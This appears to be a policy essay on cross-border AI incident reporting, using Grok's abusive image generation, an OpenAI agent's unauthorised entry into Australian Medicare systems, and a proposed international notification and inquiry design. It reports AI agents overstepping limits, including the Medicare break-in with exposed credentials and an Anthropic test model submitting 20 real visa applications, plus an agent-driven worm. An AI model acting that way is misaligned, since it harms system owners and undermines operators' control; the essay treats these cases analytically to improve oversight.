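The EU is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although it was built into the platform. Vergnolle cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that users made with Grok, and asks whether the EU needs new rules if it can't enforce existing ones in so clear a case. A new ban on AI tools that undress people took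 effect on 2 December. Her criticism of the delay in enforcement is fair, but the ban is still useful because it covers the AI system itself as well as the platform that spreads the images. Much of the most graphic material came from Grok's own website and app.

### Where each kind of order works

A country can block a hosted chatbot within days, and the developer loses customers there until it meets the country's terms. But a block in Malaysia does not help a Malaysian woman whose photograph someone in another country has edited with the chatbot.

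When a foreign model runs inside a local product, the local authority can act on the product. The Lisbon hospital could stop using the triage tool the same night, and the Dublin firm could add a filter or switch to another model. But the Californian model would still have the same fault in other companies' tools. Yicai's report mentions a channel for companies that build on a general-purpose model to complain to the Commission about its provider, which the Dublin firm could use. The firm would also have to retest its tool after any repair to the model, because the new version might rank patients differently in cases that had never caused trouble.

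Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University found images of child abuse in a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and urged sites to stop distributing versions without safeguards. Runway, which had published the model, removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024 without a clear explanation, but copies uploaded by others stayed online. Authorities can still act against those who run a copy or sell a service based on it, and can ask hosting sites to remove the files. Removal makes the model harder to find, which hinders casual users much more than criminals.

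An agent that enters a foreign server may belong to a company that sells nothing in the affected country. OpenAI sells ChatGPT in Australia, so the government could in theory have threatened to block it over the Medicare access. Blocking ChatGPT would have cut off Australian users without stopping the experimental agent. Blocking the agent's network addresses would have been unreliable, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had relayed their traffic through an unrelated service. A smaller country without OpenAI customers could not make that threat. It could repair its own systems, ask the developer to stop, and ask an American authority to act if the developer refused.

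### One country's order and everyone's model

A developer that agrees to a fix must also decide where to apply it. X said that Grok would stop undressing pictures of real people in places where doing so is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). A company has good reasons to follow each country's law separately, but a regional fix depends on the user's location, not the victim's. Someone in a country without such a law can still use Grok to undress a picture of a woman in Jakarta and post it where her neighbours will see it.

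The objection to worldwide orders is that every country could issue them. In 2024, X hid a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users in Australia but not elsewhere. Australia's online safety regulator wanted it hidden from everyone, but a judge refused to extend a temporary order requiring this. He reasoned that worldwide removal was more than the law could reasonably require, since it would let Australia decide what people in other countries could see. In a 2019 case about insults on Facebook, however, the EU's highest court held that EU law doesn't stop national courts from ordering worldwide removal within the limits of international law.

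DeepSeek shows how one country's rules can affect a model that people use everywhere. Chinese regulations require chatbots to avoid content that the government considers subversive, and DeepSeek's chatbot evaded questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings from users in Europe and America as well. Because the weights were open, the American company Perplexity was able to retrain a copy within weeks to answer such questions. Users of a closed model could not have removed the restriction this way.

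These cases concern what people may say or see, and countries disagree about that. Break-ins by agents are different, because practically every country forbids entering someone else's computer without permission. Training agents to stop at an access block removes no legitimate use anywhere, and it would make little sense for an agent to respect access controls only in Australia, since it may not know which country a server is in. Likewise, no country wants the triage tool to rank a heart attack as a minor problem, so there is no reason to correct that fault in Portugal and leave it in Brazil. A sensible rule would be to fix a fault everywhere if all the countries where people use or encounter the model would call it a fault. Otherwise, the order would apply only where it is law, along with whatever protects that country's residents from users abroad.

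That rule leaves some hard cases. Countries may agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage suicide but disagree about when it should alert the police, and a developer that reports more conversations in one country may endanger users in another where the police are less trustworthy. Regulators compromised on similar differences over the 737 MAX. The repaired software is essentially the same everywhere, but the EU and Canada set some of their own procedures for pilots. They could do this because they had kept the aircraft grounded until their own engineers were satisfied.

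## Proposed international arrangements, tested on the same cases

Regulators could compare findings on the 737 MAX because aviation treaties had connected them for decades. Governments have no equivalent for AI. Several international bodies deal with AI incidents, but they mostly study past events or compare testing methods. An official who had to warn another country urgently would use the channels that cybersecurity teams and diplomats already run.

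### What exists between states

The OECD's reporting framework gives governments a common set of 29 fields for describing an incident, but a ministry that fills them in still has to find someone to send the report to. The OECD also runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which it presents as an evidence base for policymakers. The monitor collects news reports, so the Medicare access could not have appeared there until Albanese announced it.

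Volunteers and press reports supply the two main public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, submitted an incident to each and compared their contents. In May 2024 the databases held 657 and 905 incidents respectively but shared only six fields: a number, a headline, a description, a date, the developer and the deployer. Only AIAAIC recorded the country. Four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's entries, and its main sources were American and European news outlets. A harm in Kenya that only local radio covered would probably appear in neither database.

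In 2023, the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers. Companies can show how they follow it by answering a questionnaire about their risk management, including how they handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

The network of national AI safety and security institutes is more promising. Ten members, including Australia, Kenya, Britain, the EU and the United States, launched it in November 2024 and have since tested models together. China is not a member. The institutes have staff who could understand a notice about an agent, but their shared work is on measurement and evaluation. Australia's institute heard about the Medicare access nine days after OpenAI's email, so the institutes would also need a reliable way to pass notices to the agencies that run the affected systems.

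| Arrangement | Who supplies the information | Can it carry an urgent, confidential notice? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework | Anyone who adopts the form | No. No office receives the forms |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | News outlets | No. It covers only published events |
| AI Incident Database and AIAAIC | Volunteers, mostly from press reports | No. Editors publish what they accept |
| G7 questionnaire | Developers, voluntarily | No. The answers are public and describe general practice |
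| Network of AI institutes | Government experts | Possibly, through personal contacts, but no rule requires it |
| National cyber response teams | System owners, companies and other teams | Yes, for break-ins |

The United States began building its own reporting channel in October 2026. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for developers, including channels for reporting near misses as well as incidents. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected.

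A test by Anthropic had given the government a clear example. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The Medicare access is harder to fit into the definition because the barriers belonged to Services Australia, not to the agent's operator. In any case, Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such events. Reports made through the American channel go to American agencies, and Hoefer mentions no step at which those agencies would warn a foreign government.

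### The main proposals

The research group Convergence Analysis (2024) found no serious proposal for international coordination on AI incident reports but expected some within two or three years. Several now exist, though most cover only part of the problem.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes combining three kinds of report. Companies would have to report certain incidents, professionals could volunteer others, and the public and journalists could report whatever they noticed. Each kind would fill gaps left by the others. American health care had relied on voluntary reports, which missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. One authority would set a minimum list of fields, individual agencies could add their own, and an independent board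 would investigate the most significant cases. Dixon and Frase designed this for the United States, but the minimum list would also work between countries with separate systems.

Agarwal and Nene concentrate on reporting forms, calling for common categories of harm and severity, matching database fields and regular audits of data quality. They suggest that the International Telecommunication Union draft model rules. Their second paper, *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (2025), divides governance into laws, standards, assessment procedures, tools and certification. It finds that most jurisdictions lack legal mandates, common categories, procedures and certification for incident reporting. A template alone is therefore unlikely to achieve much, since people have little reason to fill it in without a law or a reward.

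The eight escalation criteria from Gomez and colleagues would help governments decide which incidents need an international response. Governments would still need to agree on who sends notice of an incident and who receives it.

Sam Altman made the most prominent proposal. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for global standards on 23 September. According to *AI事故誰通報？* (林, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site yam News, he asked for shared grades for incidents, fast reporting, and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. He did not name a body to receive the reports or a deadline. OpenAI's policy paper, which *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026) dates to 21 September, left each government to decide whether to make the standards law. Altman spoke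 13 days after OpenAI had sent its report of the Medicare access to a public mailbox, and Albanese announced the access within a day of the speech.

UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), a UN agency in Geneva, called for mandatory reporting after OpenAI told the agency about activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026).

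None of these proposals sets out a full duty to warn the affected country, or says which state would lead an inquiry. The nuclear accident convention and Annex 13 supply models for both. The strongest design that a group of states could assemble from existing parts would have four rules:

- **Notice.** Within 24 hours of learning that its agent entered a system without permission, a developer tells the system's owner, the affected country's contact point and its own government.
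- **A second route.** The developer's government immediately repeats the notice to the affected government, so the warning does not depend on the company alone.
- **Inquiry.** The affected country leads and has a right to the records. The developer's country sends a representative, with the company's engineers as advisers, and other affected countries may join.
- **Records.** The developer preserves a fixed list of data, as GovAI recommends, and everyone uses one form and one reference number.

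### The Medicare access under the strongest design

This timeline assumes that these rules were in force on 12 August 2026, by which date OpenAI's security team had a record of the access. The hour is not public, so the clock starts at 9 am that Wednesday in Canberra (4 pm Tuesday in San Francisco). The timeline also assumes that everyone acts promptly.

| Hour | Time in Canberra | Under the design | What actually happened |
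|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wednesday, 9 am | OpenAI records the access and locks the agent's transcript and the model version against deletion | OpenAI made an internal record |
| 4 | 1 pm | OpenAI writes to and phones Services Australia and the Signals Directorate, and tells the American contact point | OpenAI emailed a public mailbox on 10 September |
| 6 | 3 pm | The American contact point, where it is 1 am, repeats the notice to Australia | No known equivalent |
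| 7 | 4 pm | The Signals Directorate warns the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which the agent tried first | OpenAI told the Institute on 24 September |
| 9 | 6 pm | The Prime Minister's office, the cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | They heard on 19 September |
| 24 | Thursday, 9 am | Australia opens an inquiry and requests the records; the United States names its representative | Services Australia first asked for details on 22 September |
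| 33 | Thursday, 6 pm | Services Australia confirms the weakness and restricts the portal | It confirmed the weakness on 15 September |
| 48 | Friday, 9 am | Investigators find the credentials in the transcript, and staff replace them | OpenAI's public apology mentioned credentials on 28 September |
| 72 | Saturday, 9 am | OpenAI sends a fuller notice listing any other Australian systems it has found | OpenAI's apology listed four systems on 28 September |

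The Prime Minister's office would have heard 38 days sooner. Warning the Institute would have needed no further search, because its name was in the transcript of the same run. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the full list, which included bodies in New South Wales and Victoria, so those states could have joined the inquiry as owners of affected systems. If OpenAI had not yet found the other intrusions by Saturday, Australia's investigators could have asked it to search its records for every Australian government address.

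The rules would still not have helped during the weeks before OpenAI found the access, and Services Australia might have deleted the access logs it needed for comparison by then.

The credentials are the weakest point in the timeline. OpenAI's email was unreliable about the credentials even after four weeks of review, and a notice written in four hours would hardly have been better. Staff could have replaced them on Friday only if investigators had the transcript by then, or if OpenAI had admitted that it hadn't checked and advised replacing them anyway. A dispute over access to the transcript could easily have lasted longer than three days.

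The inquiry would also have faced the limits METR faced at OpenAI, because explaining the model's behaviour would require running the unreleased model and searching its training data. If the company refused, Australia would have to rely on the American government to compel it.

OpenAI's own promise would have achieved a good part of the improvement. In September it pledged to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to disclose between 18 and 24 August, at least 17 days before the email. A voluntary deadline is useful, but OpenAI can change it, and other developers don't have to follow it.

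The design would have worked less well for UNCTAD. Swiss authorities may not enter UN premises without consent, so Switzerland could not lead an inquiry there on its own authority. The rules would have to let an international organisation receive notices and take part in its own right.

### A scattered harm under the same design

The triage tool from the Lisbon example is a different test because each country sees only one or two cases. Suppose hospitals in twenty countries use the tool, and before the man in Lisbon dies, an international database run like the WHO's for medicines holds eleven reports of heart attacks that the tool ranked as minor. The reports come from nine countries, none of which has sent more than two.

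| Hours after the death | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The man dies on Monday evening, and staff blame the crowded waiting room |
| 12 | A doctor reviewing the case sees the tool's ranking and files the common form, with the version and time |
| 16 | The hospital tells the Dublin firm, which saves a copy of the current version and its settings |
| 24 | The database groups the report with the eleven earlier ones |
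| 36 | Analysts ask hospitals how many patients the tool ranked, and how often nurses make the same mistake |
| 48 | All twenty countries get a provisional alert, and hospitals have nurses recheck patients with chest pain |
| 72 | The firm stops the tool from giving chest pain the lowest urgency, and tells the Californian developer |

Rechecking patients takes little effort, so hospitals could start before anyone had proved that the tool was at fault. The fix at hour 72 is only a filter, and the tool could still rank patients as minor cases if their heart attacks cause no chest pain, which is more common in older people and people with diabetes. Correcting that might take weeks of retraining and testing.

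The quick result depends on the eleven earlier reports. Without them, the report from Lisbon would be an isolated case, and the analysts would have no reason to warn anyone. For those reports to exist, doctors in nine countries would have had to suspect the software and fill in a form. The combination of mandatory, voluntary and public reports that Dixon and Frase propose would help most in gathering such reports. Requiring only developers to report would achieve little, since the Californian company would not know that anyone had died.

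It is also unclear who should lead the inquiry, since at least nine countries have an equal claim. Ireland could obtain the tool's documents and logs most easily, although it would be investigating one of its own companies. A workable rule would let Ireland gather the evidence while the affected countries choose the lead investigator. Portugal and the others would have a right to read everything, and an American representative would help obtain the model's records. Agreeing on this would probably take more than three days, so hospitals shouldn't wait for it before acting on the alert.

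### Objections and replies

The first notice does not need to include trade secrets from developers' records, which they may object to sharing. Transcripts are more sensitive, but a treaty could let investigators read them on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, and let the lead state, not the company, decide what to publish.

State secrecy is harder to deal with. No large power is likely to sign a treaty without a national security exception that would let it, for instance, keep a weakness in encryption secret. The exception could cover only technical details, so a state would still have to tell another country when an incident had affected that country. But each state would decide for itself when the exception applied, and others would have no way to check.

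Rival governments also have reasons to doubt each other's notices. According to 林, OpenAI's paper lists ten countries as starting points for cooperation, and China is not among them. China's own rules restrict what companies may tell foreigners about software flaws. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for a narrow agreement between rivals in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Each had reason to fear that the other would mistake an accident for an attack. An AI agent inside a ministry's server looks much like a spy, so Washington and Beijing have a similar reason to explain such events quickly. But a spy agency could falsely blame a runaway agent, and a notice without logs would not show whether the claim was true.

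Companies also fear that prosecutors and plaintiffs will use their reports against them, and Hoefer points out that the more useful a report is, the more sensitive it becomes. GovAI suggests pilot schemes to protect companies that report early. Convergence Analysis points to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which aviation workers who report confidentially to NASA get limited immunity. The immunity covers inadvertent violations, not crimes or accidents, and workers must report within ten days.

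That system is a better model for engineers than for companies. An engineer at an AI developer who saw an agent enter a foreign server could tell a neutral body without waiting for the legal department. Convergence Analysis credits the system with a drastic fall in the death rate of American aviation, probably too generously, since aircraft, training and air traffic control improved in the same decades. Protection for a company's notice would also have to apply across borders to be of much use, so states could agree in a treaty that none of their courts would admit the notice itself as evidence.

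A small country can receive notices with little more than a monitored address, but it may lack the specialists to investigate. It would then need the right to delegate the investigation, as Annex 13 allows, and help from a larger country's AI institute. Australia plans to build its own expertise partly through developers. PM&C recommended exploring secondments and staff exchanges with AI companies. These would give Australia people who can read an agent's logs, though they should not investigate a company that recently employed them.

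Exempting small companies would leave a large gap in reporting. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. Half of the agents people downloaded were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could browse the web or control a computer. A reasonable compromise would exempt small firms from long reports and audits but still require the short first notice, which an engineer can write in a day.

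The strongest objection to any design that starts with the developer comes from open-weight models. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that copies itself between devices) that changed its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer could neither see nor stop it, and the government of the country where it started might know less than the victims.

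Matias and Zhang argue that such models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. In practice, the first reports would come from the owners of infected machines, and national response teams would pass them on as they do with ordinary worms. The common form and reference number would still help those teams match their cases. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to their operators. That would help with careless operators, but a criminal running an open-weight model on his own computer could remove any identifying mark.
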